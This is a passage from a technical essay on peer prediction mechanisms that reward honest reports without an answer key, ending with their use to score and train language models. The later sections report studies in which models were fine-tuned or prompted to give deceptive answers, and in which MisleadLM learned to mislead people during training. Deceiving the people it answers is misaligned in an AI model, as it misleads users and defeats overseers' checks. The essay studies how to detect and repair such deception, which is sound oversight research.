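*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* uses this to explain why dishonesty doesn't earn a higher reward. Suppose Alice calls the product "good" after half of her bad impressions. Her "bad" reports are as informative as before, but her "good" reports now mix good and bad impressions. The mutual information between her reports and Bob's falls from 0.066 to 0.022. If she always said "good", it would be zero.

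Garbling her impression can't make Alice's report contain more information about Bob's than the impression did, because anyone who knew the impression could garble it in the same way. This result, called the data-processing inequality, assumes that Alice's report depends only on her impression and perhaps on chance. If she saw Bob's review first and copied it, her report could contain far more information about his than her impression did.

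After subtracting the −0.693 that a forecast without Alice's report would earn, her average score under the 2005 mechanism equals the mutual information only when both she and Bob are honest. If she garbles her reports, she scores even less than the mutual information, because the mechanism treats each "good" as honest and makes an overconfident forecast. Her average score for being too nice is about −0.002, while the mutual information is 0.022. If she reversed every report, someone who knew about the reversal could still predict Bob's answers just as well from hers, so the mutual information would stay at 0.066, but her score would be −0.205.

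### From ratings to written reviews

A designer can estimate how often a "good" rating follows another "good" rating, but there are far too many possible written reviews to do the same for text. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), used a language model to supply the missing probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Alice's score is

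ln P(Bob's review | Alice's review)

To calculate it, the researchers put Alice's review in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to Bob's. If both mention the same missing experiment, Alice's review should make that part of Bob's more probable. The researchers prove that if the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones, a reviewer can gain almost nothing by being dishonest when the other reviewer has been careful and honest.

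Two reviews can also predict each other because they have similar writing styles or describe the same paper. To reduce the effect of style, Lu and colleagues first had a language model summarise each review in a standard format. In a second version of the score, they also put the paper's abstract in the prompt. Repeating the abstract then adds little to a review's score, because the model already has that information.

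They tested the method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, and on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They used Llama-2-70B to calculate the probabilities. For each test, they scored a review against another review of the same paper or restaurant, then made the first review worse and scored it again.

Replacing a conference review with one of a different paper lowered the score in 85% of cases, and deleting every other sentence lowered it in 62%. For Yelp reviews, the figures were 67% and 55%. The researchers suggest that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter and more varied.

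They also replaced human conference reviews with ones written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they assumed would be worse. The average score fell for both models, and fell more for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's review scored lower than the human one in 56% of cases without the abstract in the prompt and in 66% with it. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 71% and 76%.

A small average difference can be enough to motivate reviewers, because they can expect to earn more for better work. But a method that ranks the human review above GPT-4's only 56% or 66% of the time is unreliable for judging any single review. The experiment also didn't pay anyone, so it tested whether scores fall when reviews get worse, not whether people write better reviews when scored this way. Both GPT models are now badly out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would compare with human reviewers.

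### Scoring reviews without an answer key

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the method into a way to measure the quality of reviews. Their score also takes into account how probable Bob's review was without Alice's:

ln P(Bob's review | Alice's review) − ln P(Bob's review)

The second term doesn't depend on what Alice writes, so subtracting it doesn't affect her incentives, but it does make scores easier to compare. A long review has a very low probability whatever is in the prompt, so without the subtraction Alice would score badly just because Bob had written a lot. If her review makes a criticism in Bob's five times as probable, that criticism adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to her score, however improbable it was before. The average score over many pairs of reviews is an estimate of mutual information.

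Xu and colleagues compared this score with asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews. The two methods agreed with human ratings about equally well. But GPT-4o's grades rose significantly when the researchers added the same meaningless sentences to every review or had a language model rephrase the reviews. The mutual-information scores did not rise significantly in either case. The added sentences contain nothing about what another reviewer thought of the paper, so they shouldn't make that reviewer's comments easier to predict.

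The researchers then used the score to rank language models by their reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. Within each model family, larger models tended to score higher. New papers and human reviews appear every year, so the test can always use papers that the models have not seen in training.

However, the score only rewards what a review has in common with another. A model may get no credit for finding a real error in a proof that the human reviewer missed, but its score will rise if it makes the same mistaken objection as the reviewer.

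## Equilibria in which everyone misreports, and mechanisms that remove them

Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the 2005 mechanism, but another equilibrium pays Alice and Bob more. Honest reports earn each of them −0.627 on average. If both always say "good" without trying the product, their reports always match and each earns −0.386. As in the earlier example of universal denial, neither gains by switching alone, because a mismatch earns −1.139. This equilibrium is uninformative, meaning that the reports don't depend on the signals, so the asker learns nothing despite paying more than for honest reports.

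Alice and Bob could also swap the labels, reporting "bad" after a good impression and "good" after a bad one. Their reports still match whenever their impressions do, which is 68% of the time, so each earns

0.68 × (−0.386) + 0.32 × (−1.139) = −0.627

which is exactly what honesty earns. If Alice alone went back to honesty, she would match Bob only 32% of the time and earn −0.898. This is a relabelling equilibrium. The reports contain as much information as honest ones, but an asker who takes them literally will get everything backwards.

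*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that peer prediction with two possible answers has between seven and nine equilibria. The example with Alice and Bob has all nine, including one in which both choose their reports by tossing a coin. Swapping labels is not always an equilibrium. In the earlier example where 65% of impressions are good, a reviewer with a bad impression whose peers all swap does better by saying "bad" (an expected score of about −0.7) than by swapping too (about −0.8).

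Uninformative equilibria are harder to avoid. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings for two respondents and a single question with two possible answers. In that setting, any mechanism that asks only for answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff than the honest one.

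With more respondents, the problem can be solved if the designer knows the prior and one answer is more common than the other. Kong and colleagues choose the scoring rule carefully and fine each respondent whenever all the other respondents give the same answer. Nobody can affect their own fine, so the fines don't change anyone's incentives, but they make it unprofitable for everyone to answer "good". The group has to be large enough that honest respondents are rarely unanimous. In one example, where the share of good impressions could be anything from 50% to 90%, 30 respondents are enough.

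### Players who abandoned honesty

Equilibria in which everyone misreports are a practical problem only if people find them. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people do, using nearly 2,000 online workers. Players imagined visiting a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave gummy bears. Each player privately received a candy and reported either M&M's or gummy bears to a clown, who paid them according to everyone's reports. The players couldn't communicate, but they saw a summary of the others' reports after each of 20 or 30 rounds.

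In the first version, three players earned $1.50 for matching claims of M&M's, $1.20 for matching claims of gummy bears, and 10 or 30 cents for a mismatch. Honest players would have averaged 91 cents. The share of games in which everyone's strategy was to always claim M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. In the second version, both kinds of match paid $1.50. By the end, players had settled on claiming gummy bears, the more common candy, in 36% of games and on honesty in fewer than 4%.

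Gao and colleagues then tried two payment rules for four players that compared each player's claim with the other three. Under one rule, everyone claiming the same candy was no longer an equilibrium. Under the other, it paid only 15 cents, while honesty paid an average of 50 cents. Few games settled on a false equilibrium of this kind, but none settled on honesty. When players instead received a flat 90 cents per round, two-thirds were honest in every round, compared with about 15% in the first version.

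The flat-pay players also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so pay may not explain the whole difference. Kong and colleagues raise two other objections. Reporting a candy takes almost no effort, and the researchers told players only the payoffs, whereas a real surveyor would also suggest honesty as a strategy. The first is a good reason not to conclude that flat pay works better in general, because someone paid a flat fee to review essays could save time by not reading them. But when a task takes effort, an uninformative equilibrium is also more tempting, because always giving the same answer takes none. The second is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

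Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. It offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to coordinate on one.

### Comparing answers across tasks

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a solution that uses several tasks. Suppose Alice and Bob both review products 1, 2 and 3. The mechanism gives each of them one point if their reports on product 1 match, and subtracts a point if Alice's report on product 2 matches Bob's on product 3. The reviewers don't know in advance which products will be used for which comparison.

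Honest reports on the same product match 68% of the time. Reports on different products match 50% of the time, because the products are unrelated and "good" and "bad" are equally common. The average score is therefore

0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18

If both always say "good", they always match, both on the same product and across products, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction also penalises milder inflation. If both say "good" after half of their bad impressions, they still match 67% of the time on the same product but now match 62.5% of the time across products, so their score falls to 0.045.

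Shnayder and colleagues call the resulting guarantee strong truthfulness. Two honest reviewers earn more on average than they would with any other pair of strategies, except that they earn the same if both swap the labels. The guarantee holds for questions with two answers if a good impression by one reviewer makes a good impression by the other more likely. It requires only two reviewers and three tasks.

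Always saying "good" is still an equilibrium under this rule. If Bob does it, Alice earns 0 on average whatever she reports, so she has no reason to change. A mechanism that only compares reports with one another cannot eliminate every uninformative equilibrium, but it can make those equilibria pay less than honest reporting.

### More than two answers

The rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose Alice and Bob grade essays as "poor", "fair" or "good", and when one finds an essay poor, the other is more likely than usual to find it fair. The table, with invented numbers, shows how many percentage points more often each pair of honest grades occurs on the same essay than on different essays.

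| | Bob: poor | Bob: fair | Bob: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: poor | +4 | +2 | −6 |
| Alice: fair | +2 | +4 | −6 |
| Alice: good | −6 | −6 | +12 |

Honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.20. If both report "fair" whenever they think an essay is poor, they also match when one finds it poor and the other fair. Their score rises to 0.24, and the asker can no longer distinguish poor essays from fair ones.

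The rule is safe if one student giving a grade makes every other grade less likely from a second student marking the same work, but this condition often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues tested it on 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another, covering 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

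Their Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often on the same essay than on different essays, so "poor" and "fair" now match. Honest graders earn 0.24, the sum of the positive numbers in the table. No strategy can earn more, because that sum already includes every positive entry and no negative ones. A grader who ignores the essays earns 0, since each row and column adds up to zero.

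This guarantee, called informed truthfulness, is slightly weaker. No pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and any pair in which someone ignores their signals earns less, but other strategies can earn the same. In the example, graders who merge "poor" and "fair" also earn 0.24, so they have no reason to distinguish them.

The mechanism works with two respondents and three tasks if the designer knows which pairs of answers tend to occur together. A designer who doesn't know can estimate this from the reports, using half of the tasks to decide what counts as a match for the other half. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy, and the number of tasks needed grows with

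n³ × log(1/δ) / ε²

where n is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that anyone could gain over honesty, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving ε requires four times as many tasks, and doubling the number of answers requires eight times as many.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the other respondent

Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, honesty is best for Alice if Bob is honest too. If he swaps the labels, she earns 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 for honesty and 0.18 for swapping as well. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removes this dependence by using the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. For two answers, it is

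P(good, good) × P(bad, bad) − P(good, bad) × P(bad, good)

where each pair gives Alice's report and then Bob's. For honest reviewers, this is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, and it is zero if their reports are unrelated.

The mechanism divides the tasks into two groups, builds a matrix for each group counting how often each pair of reports occurs, and pays the product of the two matrices' determinants. With two tasks per group, each determinant averages 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, so the average payment is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324.

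Alice's reporting strategy multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. The number is 1 if she is honest, 0.5 if she says "good" after half of her bad impressions, and 0 if she always says "good". Bob's strategy multiplies it by another such number, which Alice can't change. Honesty therefore maximises her average payment whatever Bob does.

Swapping the labels changes the sign of both groups' determinants, so their product stays the same. Alice therefore loses nothing by swapping the labels by herself, whereas she would lose under the other rules. The table gives her average score for several strategies.

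| Strategy | 2005 mechanism | Dasgupta–Ghosh | Determinant, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.627 | 0.18 | 0.0324 |
| Both always "good" | −0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Both say "good" after half of bad impressions | −0.634 | 0.045 | 0.0020 |
| Both swap labels | −0.627 | 0.18 | 0.0324 |
| Only Alice swaps labels | −0.898 | −0.18 | 0.0324 |

Kong calls this guarantee dominant truthfulness. Honesty is at least as good on average as any other strategy, regardless of what the other respondents do. If the others are honest, honesty is also strictly better than ignoring one's signals, provided that the matrix of joint probabilities for two respondents' honest reports has a nonzero determinant. The determinant is zero if, for example, two of the answers lead to the same forecast of the peer's report. The designer doesn't need to know how the signals are related. With C possible answers, the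 mechanism needs at least two respondents and 2C tasks, so four tasks for a yes-or-no question and ten for a grade from 1 to 5.

The small number of tasks makes the payments very noisy. With four tasks, honest reviewers are paid 1 about 6% of the time, −1 about 2% of the time, and 0 otherwise. They would need to answer many more questions before the payments reliably distinguished careful work from careless work. In *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, Kong (2021) constructs a wider family of mechanisms with the same guarantee and finds that the determinant may not be the best choice for motivating effort.

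A designer can't instead base payments on the ordinary mutual information between the reports. Its formula contains logarithms, so no fixed number of tasks can give an estimate that is exactly right on average, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) studied which other measures are zero for unrelated reports, never rise when someone garbles their signals, and can be estimated correctly on average.

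With three or fewer tasks, the only such measure is always zero. With four or five tasks and two possible answers, the only nonzero ones are multiples of the squared determinant. With six tasks, there are others. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule needs only three tasks because it assumes that the reviewers' impressions tend to agree, while Aznag and colleagues require the measure to work however the signals are related. If the number of tasks can vary at random, they can use a measure that needs fewer than three on average, although some respondents may have to do many more.

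### Why honesty cannot always beat relabelling

None of these mechanisms rewards honest reports more than it rewards both reviewers swapping labels. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that this is unavoidable if the mechanism doesn't depend on the prior. For any such mechanism and any relabelling, there is some prior under which reviewers get at least as high a reward when they all relabel as when they are all honest.

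Imagine two towns that are mirror images. In Northtown, 70% of restaurant visits leave a good impression, and in Southtown 70% leave a bad one. If everyone in Southtown reports good visits as bad and bad visits as good, their reports follow the same pattern as honest reports from Northtown, and reviewers in both towns have the same expectations about one another's reports. A mechanism that uses only the reports must therefore pay the two groups the same on average, and if honesty is an equilibrium in Northtown, swapping is an equilibrium in Southtown.

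The mechanism cannot make honesty pay strictly more than swapping in both towns. Suppose it pays honest reviewers $5 on average in Northtown and $4 in Southtown. Southtown's reviewers can then average $5 by swapping. If the amounts were reversed, Northtown's reviewers could do the same. If honesty pays the same in both towns, swapping pays that amount too.

Relabelling is probably a minor problem for ordinary surveys. Kong and Schoenebeck describe it as unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, reviewers who all swap "good" and "bad" gain nothing over honesty, and anyone who swaps alone loses. A designer who knows that most impressions in Southtown are bad would also notice if most reports were good. The determinant mechanism offers less protection because a lone reviewer can swap without losing anything.

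Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a mechanism that comes close to the limit for a single question. Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, it asks respondents for predictions as well as answers. It rewards individuals for agreement, but the group earns more when people who give different answers differ more. Respondents who know one another's strategies each have an incentive to agree more, which reduces what the group earns. Honesty pays the same as relabelling and more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

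### When the average isn't all that matters

The guarantees concern average scores, so they assume that each extra point is worth the same to a respondent. This is often unrealistic. A platform might dismiss anyone with a negative score, or a student might care only about passing.

Suppose Alice and Bob review two products, and the mechanism uses each product once to reward agreement and once for the subtraction, then averages the two results. If Alice reports honestly, she scores 1 about 23% of the time, −1 about 5% of the time, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.18. If she always says "good", she scores 0 every time. If she would lose her job over a negative score, she may therefore prefer to always say "good", even though honest reports score higher on average.

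Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stronger requirement. If the others are honest, honesty must give a respondent at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores, however much they value each point. They found that no existing mechanism met this requirement without strong assumptions about the signals.

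One solution is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. If a score of −1 gives no chance and a score of 1 guarantees the prize, Alice wins 59% of the time if she reports honestly and 50% of the time if she always says "good". She can only win or lose, so she does best by maximising her chance of winning. But a single lottery makes the reward depend heavily on luck. Holding a separate lottery for each group of questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

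For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues designed a mechanism that usually distinguished effort from guesswork better. It sets in advance how many "good" reports to count, for example 50 out of 100. If Alice submits 60 "good" reports, the mechanism changes ten at random to "bad" and then pays her for matching Bob. Always saying "good" no longer helps, because the mechanism changes half of her reports and she matches an honest Bob only half the time. The guarantee holds if each impression makes the same impression in the other reviewer more likely, but it doesn't generally extend to three or more answers. It also doesn't cover prizes for the highest-ranked respondents, because a strategy that lowers Alice's score can still improve her chance of beating the others.

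### Tasks that are not alike

Using several tasks removes the need for a common prior. Alice and Bob can disagree about how often products are good, as long as both regard the tasks as similar before trying them. The mechanisms also require the signals for one task to be independent of those for another. If all the products came from the same batch and were either all good or all bad, honest reports would match 68% of the time, whether they were about the same product or different ones. The Dasgupta–Ghosh score would then be 0.68 − 0.68 = 0, the same as for always saying "good".

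Kong assumes that each respondent uses the same strategy on every task. Shnayder and colleagues show that their mechanism doesn't need this assumption if each respondent sees the tasks in a different random order. Alice and Bob could agree to say "good" about the first product they see and "bad" about the second, but they wouldn't be talking about the same products. This protection disappears if they can recognise products in some other way. If half have red packaging and half have blue, both reviewers could call the red ones good and the blue ones bad. They would match every time on the same product and half the time on different ones, and earn

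1 − 0.50 = 0.50

which is far more than the 0.18 they would earn for honest reviews. Graders could similarly judge essays by their length. Shnayder and colleagues conclude that their mechanism discourages such shortcuts only if honest opinions earn more than any of the alternatives would. They mention a proposal to check a random fraction of the reports against the truth, which would give respondents a reason to do the work, but it requires an asker who can find out the right answer in at least some cases.

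## Training and ranking language models with peer prediction

A developer can use a peer prediction score as a reward in training, so peer prediction can influence a language model even if the model doesn't want money. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried using peer prediction to train and rank models on questions that the developer can't check. They used nearly the same score that Xu and colleagues used for reviews, and calculated it with a much weaker model.

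Qiu and colleagues begin their slides about the method by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The obvious answer, 3, is the ratio of the radii and misses the turn added by the trip around the circle. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. An asker who can't do the geometry could therefore look for the person who predicts others' answers better than others predict theirs.

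This depends on people answering honestly. If the asker rewards people for predicting others and for being hard to predict, they can make accurate predictions and answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask respondents only for an answer, which another model turns into a prediction.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu and colleagues call the respondents participants, and the model that makes the predictions the expert. In each comparison, one participant is the source and another is the target. The expert tries to predict the target's answer with and without the source's answer, and the source earns

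log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading the source's answer. The source earns ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading answer had lowered the probability to 10%, the source would have earned −0.69.

The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants, in both directions, and for every expert. With four participants and one expert, each question requires 12 comparisons. Participants get no reward as targets, but they don't know which role their answer will play, so they can't choose to be honest only when they are the source.

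To obtain the probabilities, Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question with the source's answer. They then measure the probability the expert gives to the target's exact text. They repeat the measurement with a second prompt that leaves out everything the source wrote. The answers typically contain several hundred words of reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does.

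The expert can also earn a score, log P(target's answer | source's answer) + log P(target's answer), which rewards it for reporting its true probabilities. The researchers left this score out of their experiments because they considered small models unlikely to deceive.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share a prior about how the participants' private answers are related, it is an equilibrium for participants to answer honestly and for experts to report their true probabilities. An honest participant's average score against another is the mutual information between their answers. By the data-processing inequality, no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher average score, although one in which everyone relabels their answers can give the same score.

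The theorem's claim about the highest payoff includes experts, but the proof covers only participants. If every participant always gave the same answer, an expert would predict perfectly and score 0, the maximum possible. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, an expert would average −0.627 − 0.693 = −1.32 per comparison when both reviewers were honest. This did not affect the experiments because the expert stayed fixed. It could matter if developers train experts and participants together, which the researchers list as future work.

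The theorem also compares an honest participant only with the same participant lying, so it doesn't guarantee that a participant who knows more will outscore one who knows less. If two participants are honest and the expert is ideal, both participants expect the same score, because mutual information is symmetric. Replacing separate predictions with a single score therefore removed the asymmetry that the circle puzzle relied on.

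With three or more participants, the ranking depends on whose answers share the most information with the others' answers. Suppose A is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, B and C are each right on 70%, and their errors are independent. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the mutual information between A's answers and either B's or C's is 0.052, and between B's and C's it is 0.013. A scores 0.104 in total and the others score 0.065 each, so A, the best-informed participant, ranks first. But if B and C tended to make the same mistakes, their answers would predict each other better, and both could outrank A.

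Real models don't share a common prior, which Qiu and colleagues consider the biggest barrier to using the method. Their other theorem allows participants and experts to have different priors, as long as they are all drawn from the same population. It guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that nobody can gain more than ε by being dishonest alone, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

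16(I₀ + L₀) / ε × log((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be related to another's, and L₀ limits how much two respondents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. Both are limits on the logarithm of a ratio.

Suppose both limits are 1, so that neither ratio can exceed about 2.7, and the asker chooses ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%. For a question with four options, the formula then requires 1,474 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the formula requires about 1.6 million of each. (Part of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would make these numbers larger.) Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, and the expert was so much smaller than the participants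 that it was hardly a sample from the same population. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

### Repairing a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to check their results. They first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers.

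To repair the damaged model, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer the questions and instructed one of them to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as Llama. They used its scores to make 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the damaged model to make the first more likely and the second less likely.

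The training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than training on grades from 1 to 10 given by another model, even when the grader was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the size of SmolLM. Peer prediction training had little effect on an undamaged Llama, which suggests that the training restored answers the model could already give and did not teach it anything new.

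The experiment's conditions favored the method. Three of the four participants were honest, so the deceptive answer usually stood out from the other three, and the expert might have been able to detect it without understanding the question. The deception was also artificial, because the deceptive participant was following an instruction to give false answers.

Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, meaning training that pushes a model to raise its score by any means. But they prepared all the pairs before the repair began. The damaged model never received scores for its new answers, so it could not discover answers that fool the expert. The result is good evidence that the scores can separate honest answers from deceptive ones, but much weaker evidence that they would still do so if a model trained against them for a long time.

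### Weak experts and strong participants

The researchers also used the scores to rank models without training them. With Mistral-7B as the expert, larger Llama models tended to outscore smaller ones across sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

In a separate test of deception, they had copies of the same model give either honest answers or false but convincing ones, then measured how well the scores predicted which answers were honest. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Surprisingly, the scores were more useful when the expert was much smaller than the participants, and they still worked with an expert less than a hundredth of the participants' size. Models acting as graders did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

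Adding participants or experts also helped. Adding experts helped most when the researchers weighted each one in inverse proportion to its size.

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror who hears testimony from an informant (the source) and predicts what a defendant (the target) will say. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the testimony makes little difference. Suppose this juror gives the defendant's answer a probability of 90% without testimony, 95% after honest testimony and 85% after a lie. The informant earns 0.05 for honesty and −0.06 for lying. A weaker juror might start at 25%, rise to 60% after honest testimony and fall to 10% after a lie. The informant would earn 0.88 or −0.92, so lies are much easier to detect.

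This explanation assumes that a weak juror can still use the testimony. SmolLM probably can't follow a difficult proof, but it may detect that two answers contain the same formulas and arrive at the same number. That could be enough when most participants are honest and their answers resemble one another. It would be less useful if it were the deceptive answers that resembled one another. In some of the researchers' runs with at least half the participants deceptive, the deceivers did score higher than the honest participants.

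To test a more realistic kind of deception, the researchers used MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people during training on human feedback, without being told to deceive. They compared it with several other models and again found that weaker experts were better at detecting the misleading answers. This is an important addition to the tests with prompted deception, but the misleading answers all came from one model, so the expert may partly have been detecting other differences, such as its writing style.

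Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but the asker still needs some correct answers. The approach also assumes that an expert that works on questions the asker can check will work on those the asker can't.

### What the scores measure

A score that detects deception may still not reliably show which answer is correct. When Qiu and colleagues ranked the Llama models, scores tended to rise with accuracy overall, but the correlation varied greatly by subject. The table gives the correlation between average score and accuracy in different categories.

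| Category | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Even the high correlations don't show that the scores can identify the right answer to a particular question. The two broad categories together contain 255 data points, which corresponds to three models in each of 85 domains. Some of the correlation may arise because the largest model is more accurate and also scores higher than the smallest one across many subjects. The negative figure for general knowledge may also be unreliable, since that category is narrow and probably contains few data points.

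There is good reason to expect a difference between subjects, though. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem often share intermediate steps, so one helps to predict the other. Mistaken solutions can go wrong in many ways, as they did on Ning Liu's competition problems. But on general knowledge questions, many respondents may share a misconception.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the target wrongly says it is. The expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 60%, then raises it to 75% if the source also says "yes" or lowers it to 40% if the source says "no". The source earns 0.22 for repeating the mistake and −0.41 for the correct answer. A source could score better by adding that most people wrongly believe the capital is Philadelphia, but the procedure does not require this.

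This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about honesty, not accuracy. The theorem's guarantee also applies to a source's average score, so an honest source can still lose on a particular question. But developers usually want correct answers, and Qiu and colleagues also measured the success of their training by accuracy. Training on these scores could reinforce misconceptions that participants share.

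In their slides, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If Alice knows something that nobody else knows, reporting it doesn't help anyone predict the others' answers, so she has no incentive to report it. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but they say they are unsatisfied with this solution. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to supervise very capable models, because the most valuable answers may be ones that no other participant could have given.

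### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction to improve answers without fine-tuning. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, judge whether its answers are correct. Earlier researchers had rewarded a generator and a single discriminator for agreeing, which could lead both to accept a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues instead score each discriminator by comparing its judgments with those of the other discriminators.

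The game has four steps.

1. The generator receives a question, along with an instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, and writes a response.
2. Each discriminator separately labels the response "correct" or "incorrect".
3. The method divides a batch of questions into two groups and scores each pair of discriminators with Kong's determinant mechanism. A discriminator's reward is the sum of its scores with all the others.
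4. Each discriminator shifts its probabilities towards labels that would have earned more. The majority's label then becomes the target for the generator, which earns a reward when its instruction matches that label.

The method repeats these steps, making a small adjustment each time. It multiplies the probability of each label by e raised to the power of the learning rate times the reward gradient, which measures how much the reward would rise if that label became more likely. Suppose a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 60%, the gradient is 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and the learning rate is 0.1. The new probability is

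0.6 × e^0.2 / (0.6 × e^0.2 + 0.4) = 0.65

The discriminators in the experiments were three models with about 7 billion parameters from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. They played for ten rounds on batches of eight questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of exam-style questions. The second column shows the best of four other ways of choosing answers, each combined with a majority vote.

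| Question set | Best other method | Best discriminator before the game | Majority after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

On MMLU, the game beat the best other method by about 11 points and the best individual discriminator by 8. It beat the best discriminator by only 4 points on ARC-Challenge and 1 on ARC-Easy. On GPQA, 22.5% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gain there is little evidence of whether the method can draw out expertise.

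The gains probably did not come from honesty. The distilled DeepSeek–Qwen discriminator's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%. Chen and colleagues define an honest report as one that matches the discriminator's own judgement. If the model had kept reporting its initial judgements, its accuracy would have stayed at 57%. It more likely adopted the other discriminators' labels, though its initial answers may have misrepresented what it believed. Adopting others' labels can improve accuracy, as voting does, but Kong's theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes that each report depends only on the respondent's own signal.

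### What the convergence proofs assume

Chen and colleagues also prove two results about how the models learn. One concerns regret, the difference between what a model earned and what it would have earned with the best fixed strategy. After T rounds, total regret grows no faster than the square root of T, so the limit on average regret per round shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of rounds quadruples.

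The discriminators' strategies also converge to an honest equilibrium if the learning rate falls at a suitable speed. This result is stronger than low regret because it describes the strategies the models end up with, not just their average performance.

But the proofs assume that the models start close to honest behaviour and stay there. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model already fine-tuned to be truthful and limiting how far each update can move it. They describe the honest equilibrium as unique, which can only be true within that limited range. If all the discriminators always say "correct", the determinant is zero and no single discriminator can change it, so that is also an equilibrium. Swapping the labels is another. The proof therefore gives some reason to expect that honest models will stay honest, but not that dishonest ones will become honest.

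The theory also assumes that discriminators' signals are independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption natural because the models process each question separately. This prevents the models from copying one another's first answers, but their errors can still be correlated. In the experiment, one discriminator was the same Qwen model as the generator, and another was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

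### From equilibrium to training

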